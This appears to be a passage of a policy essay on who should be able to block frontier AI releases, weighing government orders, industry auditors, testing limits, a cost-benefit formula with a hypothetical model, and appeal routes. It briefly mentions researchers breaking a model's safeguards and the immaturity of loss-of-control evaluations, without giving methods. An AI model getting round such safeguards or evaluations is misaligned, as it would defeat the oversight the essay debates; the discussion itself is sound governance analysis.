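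Castro supports a similar arrangement. He wants more money for CAISI, whose testers get access to new models because companies trust them. He suspects that companies would share less with an agency that could use the results against them. This is plausible, but the June order has already damaged that trust, since early testing with the government did not protect Fable 5.

Private verification would move the testing to licensed auditors or an industry body. Demis Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body based on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. Such a body could hire specialists more easily than a government department, but it could also create a queue. Amuse on X imagines a market with only three qualified inspectors and a nine-month wait. The shortage would then work like a ban, even if nobody had refused a release.

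Lifland gives the best reply to this approach. He agrees that officials who block models will make contested judgments because the science of risk assessment is weak, but thinks letting them decide is still "better than trusting the companies" to weigh public risks against their own profits. A published report does little good if testers discover that a model can help someone build a biological weapon and the company releases it anyway. Zvi fears that even mandatory tests and audits would have no effect on a company that treated them as a formality. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that guides its decisions.

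### How good tests are at finding danger

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more convincingly than it can show that the model lacks one. If a model breaks into a test network, people can interpret the result without a theory of AI. If the model fails to break in, the result proves much less, because a few days later someone else may find a technique that works, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5's safeguards.

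The evidence is also much better for some dangers than for others. Hacking tests have clear results, and British and American testers learned a useful amount about Kimi K3 in one week. For loss of control, Khan's review of OpenAI's June policy paper found that the measurements the company's plan relied on "do not yet exist", and that there was no certified group of assessors. She expected these to take years to build.

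This favours a power to block a model after a test finds something specific. It counts against requiring developers to prove a model is safe, because an honest developer could not meet that standard and an official could use it to refuse anything. Amodei's plan falls between the two, since it depends on how an agency defines an "unacceptable" risk. The agency could write a usable definition for hacking today, but it would be relying mostly on judgment for loss of control, where the science may support only testing without a veto for now.

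### Whether a wrong release or a wrong refusal costs more

Suppose a release has probability *p* of leading to a disaster that causes harm *H*. A block would prevent a share *s* of that harm, but would cost *C* in lost use and business. The block is worthwhile if *p* × *s* × *H* is greater than *C*.

If a hypothetical model, Wren, is worth $20 million a day to its users and its developer, Ashgrove, an 18-day block costs them $360 million.

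| Cost of the disaster | Share the block prevents | The block is worthwhile if the probability of disaster exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | All | 36% |
| $100 billion | All | 0.36% |
| $1 billion | One fifth | Never worthwhile |

Amodei, Stout and Castro could all accept this formula and still recommend opposite policies, because much of their disagreement is about the quantities in it. Amodei is thinking of disasters that could kill millions of people, for which even a tiny probability justifies a delay. Stout believes that a single release adds little to *p*. Castro expects long delays, which raise *C*, and foreign substitutes, which lower *s*.

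There is little evidence about how much harm releases or blocks cause. The Hugging Face break-in caused far less than a billion dollars of damage, so estimates of *H* depend largely on forecasts. Italy's block on ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on programmers' output, but the block was short and the programmers had alternatives.

A wrong refusal also harms different people depending on the rule. If officials block one company's model, the public can often use a rival's, but the company may lose its lead. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" for this reason, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. If a rule delays every company equally, none loses ground to the others, but the public has to wait for all the new models. An order against a single company therefore needs strong protection against favouritism, and a general rule needs a short deadline.

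Officials will probably block too many releases, because voters blame them for a disaster they allowed but rarely hear about a hospital that never got a useful tool. Companies have the opposite bias, because they receive the profits from a release but would pay for only part of the damage from a catastrophe. Lawsuits correct this only until a company runs out of money.

### Whom to trust with the decision

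Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) described the choice as between companies with huge commercial incentives and governments that may decide in secret. Recent events give little reason for confidence in either companies (the Hugging Face break-in) or officials (the June order and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic).

People's trust in officials also depends on which officials they have in mind. Sacks defended the June order, but in November he predicted that Democrats would use a federal AI department to suppress "disinformation and misinformation and dissonant thought". It is consistent to support an emergency halt and oppose routine approval, but the June order had fewer safeguards than almost any approval system now under discussion, and a Democratic commerce secretary could send the same letter. R Street warned that such a tool passes from one administration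 to the next, which should worry Sacks as much as it worries Anthropic.

The evaluators' independence is also disputed. Sacks says METR, which has investigated several of the leading companies, is too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff. The accusation matters little while METR only publishes reports, but it would matter a great deal if a METR finding could take an Anthropic competitor's model off the market. Government testers would avoid that conflict, but they work for the administration that critics fear. An agency could reduce both problems by having two unconnected groups repeat any test before relying on the result for more than a few days.

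Amodei thinks that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of powerful AI. He is much clearer about who should be able to stop a model than about who should be able to overrule that decision. His June essay names no body to hear appeals, and in November he asked for "a well-defined administrative process" but didn't say who should run it. The Senate negotiators and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors rely on federal courts, and the Center for American Progress would add Congress. Any of these plans would need an independent technical reviewer, since neither judges nor legislators are well equipped to decide whether a new filter works.

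Amodei suggests that anyone facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as whatever the government uses in the case. This would help with such an appeal, because if Commerce blocked Wren but let its own lawyers and testers keep using it, Ashgrove could use Wren too, at least to prepare its defence.
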